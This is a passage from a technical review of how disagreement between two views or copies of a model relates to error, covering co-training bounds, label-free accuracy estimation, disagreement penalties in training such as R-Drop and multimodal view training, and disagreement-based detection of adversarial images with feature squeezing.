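2. Independence also means that the graph view misses truly toxic compounds in this group as often as it misses toxic compounds in general. Call this miss rate m.
3. Every such miss is a disagreement, so (1 − 2d) × m cannot exceed d.

Therefore

m ≤ d / (1 − 2d)

If d is 2%, the graph view misses at most 2.1% of toxic compounds. The bound is much looser when disagreement is common. If half of all compounds are toxic and each view independently misclassifies 10% of each class, d is 18% and the bound is 28%, almost three times the true miss rate. For smaller samples, the full bound adds an allowance for chance, which grows with classifier complexity and shrinks with more unlabelled examples.

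Unlabelled data cannot show which label is which. If the classifiers for both views swap "toxic" and "harmless", they agree perfectly and are always wrong, so the bound holds only up to a relabelling of the classes. A small labelled sample can identify the correct labelling. Dasgupta and colleagues also let each classifier decline to answer, and they bound its error on the inputs it does answer. This gives selective prediction a theoretical basis, but only if the views are independent, which Dasgupta and colleagues say is at best approximately true in practice.

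The bound is unreliable when independence fails. If the two views share all their errors, d is 0 and the formula gives a miss rate of 0, even though each view is wrong on 10% of compounds.

### When disagreement equals the error rate

In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that two copies of one network, trained on the same data from different random starting points, disagree on new inputs about as often as each is wrong. This is surprising because the copies are far from independent and might be expected to agree almost everywhere. If each copy has an error rate of ε, the disagreement rate could be anywhere from 0 to 2ε, but in their experiments it was usually close to ε. This would make it possible to estimate a network's error rate without labels.

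Jiang and colleagues built on earlier work by Nakkiran and Bansal, who had reported a similar result for networks trained on separate data. In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues trained 100 networks in each of several ways on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. When the networks differed in both training data and starting point, the average error was 33.6% and the disagreement rate was 34.8%. When they differed only in starting point, the figures were 33.7% and 30.7%. Disagreement therefore matched the error less closely when the networks shared training data, understating it by three percentage points.

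In a problem with two possible answers, the disagreement rate of two equally accurate copies equals their error rate exactly when they share half their errors. The middle row of the earlier table shows this case, where accepting only agreed answers reduced the error rate from 10% to 5.6%. Because the copies agree on the errors they share, the equality is more useful for estimating how often a model is wrong than for finding its mistakes. With more classes, the copies can also disagree when both are wrong, so if the two rates are equal, the copies disagree on at least half of each one's errors.

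Jiang and colleagues explain the equality through calibration. Imagine training a great many copies and letting each one vote on every compound. Take the compounds for which a fraction q of the copies vote "toxic". Two randomly chosen copies disagree on such a compound with probability

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

If the votes are calibrated, a fraction q of these compounds is toxic. A random copy is wrong with probability 1 − q on the toxic compounds and with probability q on the harmless ones. Its average error is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, the same as the disagreement rate. With q = 0.9, both are 18%. The two rates are equal for every value of q, so they are also equal over the whole dataset.

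The disagreement rate equals the error rate across the group, but not for each compound. Where q is 0.9, a tenth of the compounds are harmless. The copies are wrong about these 90% of the time but disagree about them only 18% of the time, the same rate as for the toxic ones. Nakkiran and Bansal also found that disagreement exceeded error on many inputs and fell below it on many others, and that these differences cancelled out across the dataset.

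### The objection that the argument is circular

Calibration needs labels to check. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that they cannot predict when an ensemble will be calibrated. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, make it their main objection. They show that the expected disagreement rate is the average over all inputs of

1 − Σ pₖ²

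where pₖ is the fraction of copies voting for class k. This is the error rate that the ensemble would have if its own probabilities were correct. The true labels do not appear in the formula, so the disagreement rate matches the real error rate only to the extent that the probabilities match reality.

In one of Kirsch and Gal's examples, the disagreement rate is only about half the error rate. Suppose class A is correct in 70% of cases but the ensemble gives it a probability of 0.2. Two random votes disagree 1 − (0.2² + 0.8²) = 32% of the time, but a random vote is wrong 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the time. To rule out this kind of failure on new data, a user would need labels for that data, which would also let them calculate the error rate directly.

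Calibration on familiar data can't be assumed to carry over to new data. Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on new CIFAR-10 images and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken images from another source. On both, calibration got worse as they included images with more disagreement, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. The theoretical guarantee is therefore weakest when the networks disagree most, which is when a warning is most needed.

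But the same experiment supports using disagreement as a signal of error. As disagreement rose, the error rate rose almost in proportion, and the gap between the two levelled off. The calibration theory does not explain this pattern. Kirsch and Gal's objection is therefore a reason not to treat the disagreement rate as a guaranteed error rate on new data, but it does not rule out using the rate to compare more and less reliable groups of inputs.

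Jiang and colleagues also had mixed results when the test data differed from the training data. They trained networks on one style of image (photographs, artworks, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on all four, with the same seven kinds of object in each style. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, the equality held approximately except when those trained on photographs were tested on cartoons or sketches, and when those trained on sketches were tested on photographs.

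### Estimating error after the data change

Disagreement can still be useful under such a change even if it doesn't equal the error rate. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tested hundreds of networks on more than 20 changes of data, such as adding artificial fog to photographs. They plotted how often pairs of networks agreed on familiar data against how often they agreed on changed data. For many of the changes, the points fell close to a straight line, so agreement on familiar data predicted agreement on the changed data. In those cases, the accuracies of individual networks, plotted the same way, fell close to almost the same line.

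This allows a user to find the line from agreement, which needs no labels, and apply it to accuracy. Baek and colleagues first convert each percentage with the probit function, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The line is then

probit(rate on changed data) = slope × probit(rate on familiar data) + intercept

For the foggy images, the agreement line had a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. If a network has 95% accuracy on ordinary images, the probit of its accuracy is 1.645, and 0.870 × 1.645 − 0.239 = 1.192, which converts back to 88.3% accuracy on the foggy images. The line fitted to the true accuracies, with a slope of 0.834 and an intercept of −0.228, gives 87.4%, only about one percentage point below the label-free estimate.

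Baek and colleagues' best method also uses the particular network's agreement rates. Across ten changes of data, its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 0.3 to 5.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Using the agreement rate itself as the estimate gave errors of 2.6 to 9.0 points. On satellite images, the error fell from 9.0 points to 1.3.

The pattern broke down for images of cancer tissue and photographs from wildlife cameras. In both cases, agreement on familiar data poorly predicted agreement on changed data, and the estimates were off by about five points. Unlike a loss of calibration, this failure can be detected without labels, by checking whether the pairs lie on a line. For other kinds of model, such as random forests, agreement and accuracy sometimes each followed a straight line, but the two lines did not match. Baek and colleagues do not explain why neural networks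 are different or claim that the pattern is universal.

The line, like the equality between disagreement and error, describes whole datasets. A chemist could use it to learn that a model's accuracy has probably fallen to 88% on a new family of compounds, but not to identify which 12% the model gets wrong.

### Do similar representations imply similar reasoning?

All the results so far compare answers. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested whether similar internal representations show that two language models reasoned in the same way. They measured similarity with CKA, which compares how two encoders arrange a set of inputs. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions to 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and added two larger models as a check. These were separate models rather than views within one system.

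The 14 models' representations were more similar on problems that most of them failed. CKA averaged 0.897 on problems that at most four models solved and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved. It was also higher when a pair of models gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same answer (0.906). When both models were wrong, it was 0.959. If this pattern also held between two views of one input, high similarity would not indicate a correct answer and could accompany a shared error.

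Usama and Chang suggest that models spread their attention more evenly over the text of a hard problem, so each model's representation depends less on what that model has learned and more on the input all the models share. In the six models they examined, attention was spread more evenly on harder problems, but the correlations were moderate, between 0.41 and 0.48 in absolute value, and do not establish a cause.

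The difference in CKA between hard and easy problems varies more by subject than the averages suggest. CKA was higher on hard problems by 0.110 for science and 0.084 for misconceptions, but by only 0.007 for common sense. In mathematics it was lower on hard problems (0.76) than on easy ones (0.89). The unweighted average of the four differences is only 0.02, compared with 0.067 for the combined set, so part of the combined figure may come from the mix of subjects among hard and easy problems. CKA also depends on the number of inputs relative to vector length, and the groups of problems with the same and different answers vary in size.

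Networks can have similar representations even before training. Models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for trained models. The untrained models had learned nothing about the problems, so their similarity must come from the input and the architecture they share. Researchers therefore need to compare a high CKA with this baseline before treating it as evidence that two networks have learned the same thing.

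Usama and Chang also split each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict better than chance whether the model's answer would be correct. CKA between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it, so the models encoded the problems similarly but differed in the later layers that produce the answers. Late layers prepare the next token, so some of this gap may reflect the models' different vocabularies rather than different reasoning. The result suggests that agreement between early representations is weak evidence that the models' answers will agree.

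A probe trained to predict whether one model's answers were correct was right 66% of the time on other models, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. When Usama and Chang removed the information that such probes used, only 1.5% of the model's answers changed in one test and 5.5% in another. Two models can therefore share information about whether an answer is correct while making little use of it. Their method could remove only linearly encoded information.

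### What fails with one dataset or one network

Training both views on one dataset breaks the assumption that their errors are independent given the label. Both learn from the same mislabelled examples and have the same gaps in their training data, as when neither of two molecule encoders was trained on a particular chemical group. Many inputs are also hard for both. Neither the 1.2% figure nor Dasgupta and colleagues' bound therefore applies. Blum and Mitchell's other assumption, that each view is sufficient on its own, can also fail if one notation makes an important feature hard to extract.

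The equality found by Jiang and colleagues is less affected by a shared dataset, since they observed it for copies trained on the same images. But their proof treats the two classifiers as random draws from the same training procedure, so it does not cover disagreement between a graph network and a Transformer, which come from different procedures. Baek and colleagues' line holds for pairs with different architectures, but it requires at least three models, so the two branches of a molecular model are not enough.

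Two views inside one network are even less independent, because they share weights or layers or exchange features. Two random passes through the same weights are closer to the setting of Jiang and colleagues' proof, which also covers random draws from one network's predictions. However, the network's own probabilities must then be calibrated, and they note that single networks are usually overconfident, whereas ensembles of separately trained networks tend to be well calibrated. For example, suppose 99% of passes give the answer "toxic" for a group of compounds of which only 80% are toxic. Two passes then disagree about 2% of the time, but each is wrong about 21% of the time.

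No calculation from unlabelled data can rule out such shared errors, but a modest number of labels can show how common they are. In the example with 10% error in each view, a laboratory could test 200 compounds on which the views agree. It should expect two or three wrong answers if the errors are independent, 11 if the views share half their errors, and 20 if they share them all. Testing only the compounds on which the views disagree would not distinguish these cases, because with two possible answers, exactly one view is wrong in each disagreement.

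## What does a penalty on disagreement do to training?

Testing compounds on which two views agree shows how many errors the views already share. A designer can also change how often they agree by adding a disagreement penalty to the training loss, the quantity that training reduces. For one input with correct label y, and two views with predictions p and q, the loss is

loss = ℓ(p, y) + ℓ(q, y) + λ · D(p, q)

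The task loss ℓ is usually cross-entropy, which is −ln of the probability that a view gives to the correct label. D measures disagreement, for example as the squared difference or KL divergence, and can also compare the views' representations. The weight λ sets how much agreement counts relative to accuracy.

D does not depend on the label, so training can apply the penalty to unlabelled inputs. However, the penalty is equally low whether the views agree on the right answer or the wrong one.

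### Which view moves

Suppose the graph view gives a compound a 0.9 probability of being toxic, the SMILES view gives it 0.2, and the compound is toxic. Each branch computes a score, the log-odds of "toxic", and converts it to a probability. Training changes the weights to move each score in the direction that lowers the loss. The table shows how strongly training pushes each score when D is the squared difference, Σ(pₖ − qₖ)², and λ is 1. Positive numbers are pushes towards "toxic".

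| Loss | Push on the graph view (0.9) | Push on the SMILES view (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Task loss only | +0.10 | +0.80 |
| Task loss and penalty | −0.15 | +1.25 |
| Both, gradient stopped through the graph view | +0.10 | +1.25 |
| Both, gradient stopped through the SMILES view | −0.15 | +0.80 |

The task loss pushes both scores up, while the penalty pushes the graph view's score down by 0.25 and the SMILES view's up by 0.45. When λ is above about 0.4, the penalty outweighs the task loss for the graph view, so training makes a correct prediction less confident. If the compound were harmless, the combined pushes would be −1.15 for the graph view and +0.25 for the SMILES view, so the SMILES view would move away from the right answer.

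For an unlabelled compound, the penalty is the only training signal. With the squared difference, its gradient with respect to a view's logit is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that view predicts. This factor shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1, so the more confident view changes less and the other moves towards it, whether or not the confident view is right.

Stopping the gradient through one view treats its prediction as a fixed number when calculating the penalty's gradient. The loss has the same value, but the penalty changes only the other view. The fixed view acts as a teacher and keeps what it has learned from the labels. This helps if the teacher is the better view on that input, but the designer usually doesn't know which view is better. In the last row of the table, the teacher is the view that is wrong.

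When the views are instead two random passes through the same weights, stopping the gradient through one pass halves the penalty's average gradient without changing its direction, as long as both passes use the same kind of randomness and D is symmetric.

### From co-regularisation to R-Drop

The disagreement penalty developed out of co-training, in which each view labels examples for the other. Sindhwani and colleagues presented an alternative, co-regularisation, in a paper for the ICML 2005 Workshop on Learning With Multiple Views. *An RKHS for Multi-View Learning and Manifold Co-Regularization* (Sindhwani and Rosenberg, 2008) summarises the approach as learning one function per view so that the functions make similar predictions on unlabelled examples and their average predicts well on labelled ones. Penalising disagreement on the unlabelled examples leaves fewer ways to fit the labels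 by chance.

Sindhwani and Rosenberg worked with kernel methods, which make predictions from a measure of similarity between inputs. They showed that two-view learning with the penalty, called co-regularisation, is equivalent to ordinary supervised learning with a single new similarity measure that depends on the unlabelled data. Standard results on how well a method generalises therefore apply to co-regularisation.

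*R-Drop* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) applies a penalty of this kind to two passes through one neural network trained with dropout. Dropout switches off a random selection of hidden units at each training step so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Training therefore uses many partial networks, but test predictions come from the full one. R-Drop passes each input through the network twice, with different units switched off, and adds to the training loss α times the average of the two KL divergences between the predictions. Liang and colleagues proved that, for a simple linear model, limiting this divergence also limits the gap between the loss of the full network and the average loss of the partial ones.

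The penalty improved predictions on a wide range of tasks. Across eight small translation tasks, the average BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, rose from 32.44 to 34.68. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, the average score rose from 82.85 to 84.06 for the language model BERT-base and from 88.93 to 89.73 for the stronger RoBERTa-large. However, each training step processes every input twice, and the network needs more training to converge.

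The best weight, α, varied by task. Liang and colleagues used 5 for translation and between 0.1 and 1 for GLUE. If the two predictions were 0.9 and 0.2, an α of 5 would add 6.3 to the loss, compared with 1.7 from the two task losses.

Liang and colleagues also compare R-Drop with an earlier method that penalised the difference between a partial network and the full network but sent gradients only through the partial network. They argue that sending gradients through both passes is more efficient. But the earlier method also compared hidden representations instead of predictions, so its results don't isolate the effect of stopping the gradient.

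### The penalty hidden in ordinary training

Training two views on the same labels already penalises their disagreement, even when λ is 0. To see this, combine the predictions by taking the geometric mean for each class and rescaling so that the results add up to 1:

p̄ₖ = √(pₖ qₖ) / Z, where Z = Σ √(pₖ qₖ)

This is the same as averaging the views' scores before converting them to probabilities. Taking −ln of the formula for the correct class y and rearranging gives

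½(−ln p_y − ln q_y) = −ln p̄_y − ln Z

The left side is the average cross-entropy of the two views, and the first term on the right is the cross-entropy of the combined prediction. The last term measures disagreement. For every class k, the definition of p̄ gives

ln p̄ₖ − ½ ln pₖ − ½ ln qₖ = −ln Z

Averaging this over the classes, weighted by p̄ₖ, turns the left side into KL divergences:

−ln Z = ½ KL(p̄‖p) + ½ KL(p̄‖q)

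Therefore

average cross-entropy = cross-entropy of the combined prediction + disagreement

For the views (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8), Z is 0.707 and the combined prediction is (0.6, 0.4). If the first class is correct, the average cross-entropy is (0.105 + 1.609)/2 = 0.857. The combined prediction contributes −ln 0.6 = 0.511 and the disagreement contributes 0.347, which add up to 0.857 apart from rounding. If the second class is correct, the average cross-entropy rises to 1.263 and the combined prediction's contribution rises to 0.916, but the disagreement is still 0.347.

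Kulshreshtha, Kaswan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal View Training*, prove this identity for any number of views and any weights, and note that it restates a known result about ensembles. It shows that an explicit penalty changes the strength of an effect that is already there. Adding λ times the same disagreement term to the average cross-entropy gives

cross-entropy of the combined prediction + (1 + λ) × disagreement

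With λ = −1, only the combined prediction is trained, and nothing in the loss directly requires the views to agree.

### One model trained on text, speech and images

Kulshreshtha and colleagues used the identity to explain a training method for language models. The method presents each training question in three views (text, synthetic speech and an image of the printed words) and trains one model to give the same answer to all three. The loss contains only the views' task losses, with no separate penalty on disagreement. The basic version weights the views equally, while the adaptive version gives more weight to views with a higher loss, increasingly so as training goes on. The main experiments used Qwen3-Omni, which accepts all three kinds of input, and trained only a small set of added parameters.

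In one task, models learned facts about 200 invented authors and then answered reworded questions. Recall, which measures how much of the reference answer the model reproduces, was 42.3% after training on text alone, 50.7% with equal weights and 57.5% with adaptive weights. Training on text with paraphrased questions gave 54.6%, so other media aren't needed for much of the gain. Combining paraphrases with adaptive weights gave 73.9%.

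Another task was knowledge editing, which replaces a model's answer to a specific question. The adaptive method raised the score on reworded versions of 1,000 edited questions from 61.8% to 87.0%. The score on unrelated questions barely changed, from 17.5% to 18.1%. But when Kulshreshtha and colleagues averaged over four starting methods, the score on unrelated questions fell from 17.5% to 15.9%.

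In knowledge editing, the disagreement term fell from 1.10 to 0.002 with the adaptive method and rose to 1.46 with text alone. In the task about invented authors, it fell from 0.245 to 0.001 with the adaptive method and again rose with text alone. But these values were measured on 100 questions from the training set, with the model given the correct answer up to each word it had to predict. The near-zero values therefore show that the views fit the same training answers, but provide little evidence about disagreement on new questions.

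Disagreement rose in a third task, unlearning, which aims to make a model forget selected facts. It reached 0.356 with the adaptive method and 0.503 with text alone. The unlearning loss lowers the probability of the old answer and is not a cross-entropy, so the identity does not apply.

To explain why several views help with reworded questions, Kulshreshtha and colleagues divide each view's gradient into two parts. The content part is the same for all views of a fact, and the surface part depends on the wording or medium. Suppose all the parts are equally long and mutually perpendicular, and rewording a question removes its original surface part. If training raises the log-probability of the answer by a given amount in each of n views, their formula predicts that the reworded question will gain n/(n + 1) of that amount. This is half with text alone and three quarters with three views. Training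 longer on text doesn't change the ratio.

This analysis holds the gradients fixed at their starting values, which is an approximation. A measurement partway through training gave it some support. The average cosine similarity between the gradients of a view and a reworded question was 0.24 when both concerned the same fact and 0.01 when they concerned different facts. But the experiments do not show that agreement itself caused the gains, because the extra views also made the training data more varied.

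The predictions came to agree without the representations becoming closely matched. Kulshreshtha and colleagues measured how similar the outputs of the added weights were for different views of the same question, then subtracted the similarity between different questions. For knowledge editing, the result was −0.01 after text-only training and only 0.10 after adaptive training, although the predictions on the training questions had become almost identical. Comparing representations might therefore still reveal differences after the predictions have stopped disagreeing, but those differences would not necessarily point to errors.

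### Agreement by ignoring information

Training can reduce the penalty by discarding evidence that only one view has. Suppose the graph view detects a feature that splits compounds into two equal groups, one 90% toxic and the other 10% toxic. The SMILES view can't detect the feature, so it always predicts the overall probability of toxicity, 0.5. Without a penalty, the total loss is lowest when the graph view predicts 0.9 and 0.1 for the two groups. With the squared-difference penalty, the best predictions become 0.72 and 0.28 at λ = 1, and 0.57 and 0.43 at λ = 5.

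The SMILES view has learned nothing from the penalty because it had no evidence to learn from. The penalty has also made the graph view's probabilities wrong, since compounds given a 0.72 probability of toxicity are toxic 90% of the time. Both views still predict the same labels as before, so accuracy on this task would not reveal the error.

*GCCM* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a more extreme case in graph networks that generate an answer by removing noise. In training, the network receives a graph and a noisy version of the correct label, and has to recover the label. At test time, it starts from pure noise. Different noise can lead to different answers, so one way to stabilise the method is to run each graph twice, with different amounts of noise, and penalise the difference between the predictions.

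The network begins by adding up three inputs:

W₁ × noisy label + W₂ × noise level + W₃ × graph features

If training sets W₁ and W₂ to zero, both passes receive only the graph, so their predictions are identical and the penalty is zero. Ma, Wang and colleagues prove that the task loss does not prevent this shortcut, since a network can still learn to predict the label from the graph. It then becomes an ordinary predictor whose two passes agree on every graph, including those it gets wrong.

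Their experiments suggest that networks move towards this shortcut in practice. On two datasets, the noisy label and noise level contributed little to the sum after training with the penalty. Accuracy also stayed close to that of the ordinary network. On CLUSTER, a node classification dataset, it was 77.78% for the ordinary network and 78.17% with the penalty.

Ma, Wang and colleagues tried two remedies. One replaces the penalty with a contrastive loss, which requires the two representations of the same graph or node to be similar and those of different ones to be dissimilar. This alone has little effect, because the network can distinguish graphs by their features and still ignore the noisy label. The other slightly alters the graph's features in each pass, so that ignoring the noisy label no longer guarantees agreement. Accuracy on CLUSTER was 78.23% with the contrastive loss alone and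 78.82% with both remedies.

Using both remedies improved results by only 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points over the original penalty on four classification datasets. On ZINC, the one molecular dataset, the average error rose from 0.069 to 0.071, so avoiding the shortcut does not guarantee better predictions.

### Does disagreement still warn of errors?

A penalty can also make the views agree by turning an error in one view into a shared error. In the earlier example with independent errors, two views each misclassify 10% of compounds, so both are wrong on 1% and they disagree on 18%. If a penalty removes all of that disagreement, the rate of shared errors depends on how often the views converge on the right answer.

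| Outcome of the 18% | Error of each view | Disagreement | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 10% | 18% | 0.90 |
| All settled correctly | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Half settled correctly | 10% | 0% | 0.50 |

In both cases, disagreement no longer gives a warning. If the views always converge on the right answer, losing the warning is worthwhile. The laboratory can accept every prediction with a 1% error rate, whereas before it had to test 18% of compounds to get a 1.2% error rate on the rest. If the views converge on the right answer only half the time, the laboratory has lost its warning signal and the model is no more accurate. Unlabelled data can't show which outcome occurred, because the views agree everywhere in both.

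The knowledge-editing results illustrate the risk, although Kulshreshtha and colleagues did not design the experiments to test error detection. In one example, training changes the model's answer about a cyclist's citizenship from Italy to Sweden, which is false. After text-only training, the average score for giving the new answers was 95.2% when the question came as text, 28.7% as speech and 4.9% as an image, so comparing the three pathways would have exposed many of the new answers. After adaptive training, the scores were 99.7%, 99.7% and 99.5%, and the comparison would have exposed almost none.

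An editor wants this result. But training works the same way when a label is wrong by accident, and if the model learns the error through every view, looking for disagreement between the views won't detect the mistake.

A flexible model can learn almost any answer to the training questions, but some disagreement usually remains on new inputs. This disagreement might become a better signal if the penalty removes harmless differences, such as a branch's consistent overconfidence, and leaves those caused by unusual inputs. It would become a worse signal if the views learn to make the same mistakes.

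A direct test would be to train the same two-view model with several values of λ and measure, for each value, accuracy on new inputs and the AUROC with which disagreement identifies errors. Kulshreshtha and colleagues do not compare disagreement with errors, and the main results for R-Drop and GCCM concern the quality of predictions. A gain in accuracy from a penalty is therefore not evidence that the remaining disagreement still helps identify errors.

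### Training views to disagree

Some methods instead reward disagreement, and are meant for training data that several rules fit equally well. Suppose every toxic compound in a training set is large and contains a certain fragment, while the harmless ones are small and lack it. A network could learn to use either size or the fragment, and the labels would not show which is right. A penalty on disagreement would encourage two views to learn the same rule.

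Diversity by Disagreement Training (D-BAT), published in 2022, trains a second network to match the labels on the training data while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled data of a different kind, such as small compounds that contain the fragment. For two classes, it adds to the loss a penalty equal to −ln of the probability that the two networks would give different labels. If the networks give the same class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the probability that they disagree is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and the penalty is 0.30. If both give it 0.9, the probability is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71.

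DivDis, also from 2022, trains several output layers on top of one network. All of them must fit the training labels, but their predictions on unlabelled data should be statistically independent. The method then uses a small number of new labels to choose which output layer to use. GD2, a method for graphs, also increases the divergence between its views during training.

Rewarding disagreement also has a drawback. If there are two possible answers and two views disagree on every input, their error rates add up to 100%. Disagreement is then useless for finding errors, just as it is when the views always agree. These methods therefore need unlabelled data on which the competing rules give different answers, and a way to choose between them.

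Another option is to use the disagreement, without penalising it, to choose which examples a person should label. In the same 2005 proceedings as the co-regularisation paper, Markus Becker, Hachey and colleagues did this for software that finds names in scientific text. They trained two versions, one mainly on parts of words and how common they are, and the other mainly on whole words, grammar and context. They then ranked new sentences for labelling by the largest KL divergence between the two versions' predictions on any word.

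In a simulation on biomedical abstracts, this method needed about 1,100 labelled sentences to reach an F-score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 69%, while choosing sentences at random needed about 1,500. Here a human label settles each disagreement, so the two versions do not have to move towards each other to resolve it.

### Giving conflicting views less weight

Penalising disagreement makes little sense when one view describes the wrong object, as when a record is paired with another compound's spectrum. Forcing the views to agree would teach the model a false connection. Xu and colleagues penalise conflict during training even though their method is meant for data with such mismatches. Duan and colleagues instead try to identify the faulty views and give them less weight.

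Their training method relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn typical examples first and memorise faulty ones later. It has four steps:

1. Train the network until it overfits, meaning that it has begun to memorise its training data.
2. Repeatedly raise and lower the learning rate, which moves the network back and forth between underfitting and overfitting, and record the loss of every view of every example.
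3. Divide the views into a low-loss and a high-loss group by fitting two bell curves to their average losses. This gives each view a probability of being clean.
4. Start again with a new network. Views with a probability above 0.5 count fully in their own part of the loss, and the others count in proportion to their probability.

The procedure weights each view's loss by its probability of being clean, so a view with a probability of 0.2 contributes a fifth of its usual loss. Because it compares each view with the label, it can single out one view even when there are only two. However, it can't distinguish a faulty view from a wrong label or a difficult example, because all three can produce a high loss.

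When Duan and colleagues combine predictions during training, they weight each view in proportion to e raised to the power of 1 minus its conflict score. If two of three views are identical and the third has nothing in common with them, the third gets 23% of the weight instead of 33%, so a faulty view still has considerable influence on the combined prediction.

Duan and colleagues tested the method by altering views to create conflicts in up to 60% of examples, in both training and test data. On handwritten digits, its accuracy fell by 6.8 percentage points as the share of altered examples rose from 0% to 60%, compared with 10.1 points for a competing method, FUML. With few or no altered examples, it did slightly worse than FUML on some datasets. On one set of photographs with no altered examples, for instance, its accuracy was 46.9%, compared with 48.2% for FUML. They suggest that their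 method sometimes misidentifies clean views as conflicting.

Duan and colleagues kept conflicting content out of two of each affected example's views, so their tests do not show how the method would perform with only a graph and a SMILES string. A graph and a string made from the same record rarely describe different molecules. A conflict between them is more likely to come from a wrong label or from evidence that one branch missed, and in the second case the conflicting view may be right.

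## Can disagreement detect unfamiliar or adversarial inputs?

After training, a model has to answer without labels, but disagreement between its views can signal a possible error. Errors are especially likely on unfamiliar and adversarial inputs. Unfamiliar inputs differ from the training data, as when a toxicity model receives a new family of compounds. Adversarial inputs are ordinary inputs that someone has altered slightly to make the model wrong, for example by changing a few pixels of an image or a few links of a graph.

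The procedure is the same for both:

1. Run both views on a held-out set of ordinary inputs and compute the disagreement score for each.
2. Choose an acceptable false alarm rate, such as 5%, and set the threshold so that 5% of these scores exceed it. With 1,000 held-out inputs, it lies just below the 50th-highest score.
3. Run both views on each new input and compute its score.
4. If the score is below the threshold, give the model's answer. Otherwise, abstain or refer the case to a person.

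The designer can set the threshold without examples of attacks or unfamiliar inputs. The designer needs labels only if "false alarm" means an alarm on a correct prediction, because the inputs the model gets wrong must then be removed from the held-out set. The chosen false-alarm rate applies only to new inputs that resemble the held-out ones. If the data change, harmless inputs may trigger many more alarms.

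### Why most alarms can be false

The usefulness of an alarm depends on how common errors are, but AUROC doesn't, because it compares one error with one correct prediction. Suppose a disagreement score has an AUROC of 0.95, and its values for errors and correct predictions follow two bell curves of equal width. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it catches about 75% of errors. The table shows the results for 10,000 inputs.

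| Share of predictions that are wrong | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 750 of 1,000 | 450 | 63% |
| 1% | 75 of 100 | 495 | 13% |
| 0.1% | 7 or 8 of 10 | 500 | 1.5% |

When 1% of predictions are wrong, seven out of eight alarms are false. Raising the threshold until the false alarm rate is 0.5% makes about 45% of alarms correct, but the score then catches only 40% of the errors. The best threshold therefore depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with an unnecessary check.

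### Feature squeezing

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) uses this procedure to detect adversarial images. The two views are the original image and a simplified copy, and both go through the same network. An image can be simplified by allowing fewer brightness levels for each pixel or by smoothing it, for example by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood.

Adversarial changes often depend on fine detail that simplification removes. Suppose each pixel of a handwritten digit has a brightness between 0 and 1, and the simplified copy rounds it to 0 (black) or 1 (white). If an attacker raises a pixel from 0.1 to 0.4, the copy doesn't change, because both values round to 0. If the attack changes the network's prediction for the image, the prediction for the copy therefore stays the same, and the two disagree.

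The score is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities, Σ|pₖ − qₖ|, which ranges from 0 to 2. Because different attacks change the input in different ways, Xu, Evans and Qi made several simplified copies of each input and used the highest score. They aimed for a false alarm rate below 5% and tested the detector on up to eleven existing attacks.

| Images | Threshold | Successful attacks detected | False alarms | AUROC |
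|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.003 | 98.2% | 4.0% | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.14 | 84.5% | 4.9% | 0.957 |
| ImageNet | 1.21 | 85.9% | 8.3% | 0.942 |

Simplifying an image of a digit barely affects the model's prediction, so even a tiny disagreement is suspicious. The other two thresholds are much higher because simplifying a photograph can change the prediction a lot even without an attack. The ImageNet result also shows that a threshold chosen to give a 5% false alarm rate can produce more false alarms on new images, so a designer should check it on a second held-out set.

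Detection rates varied widely around these averages, depending on the attack. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught every image from some attacks but only 21% from one of the oldest. Xu, Evans and Qi suspect that this attack makes larger changes to the image, which remain after it is simplified.

They also point out that most inputs in real use are harmless. If one image in 1,000 were adversarial, only 1.7% of the CIFAR-10 detector's alarms would be right. In a separate comparison, they lowered the false alarm rate to 1.28%, and the detection rate fell to 61.9%. At those rates, 4.6% of alarms would be right.

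### Attackers who know about the detector

None of the attacks in the table took the detector into account. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) calls for a harder test, in which the attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of it. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, had already applied such a test to feature squeezing. For every digit and photograph they tried, they found an altered version that the network misclassified and the detector accepted. On CIFAR-10, the average disagreement score was lower for the altered images (0.168) than for the originals (0.225).

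The detector forced He and colleagues to make larger changes to the images. The average distortion on CIFAR-10 was 0.60, compared with 0.21 for a network without a defence, though they still considered 0.60 small. They also tested a group of classifiers in which one covered all ten digits and each of the others specialised in some of them. Disagreement within the group was supposed to reveal an attack, but for every image tested, they found an altered version to which all the relevant classifiers gave the same wrong label.

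Xu, Evans and Qi replied with their own tests on handwritten digits. With a stricter threshold and a different network, the adaptive attack succeeded on 68% of images instead of 100%. When they also capped the change to each pixel at 0.3, it succeeded on 1%. Without that cap, randomly varying the rounding point reduced success from 68% to 17%, but an attacker who prepared for several rounding points raised it to 47%.

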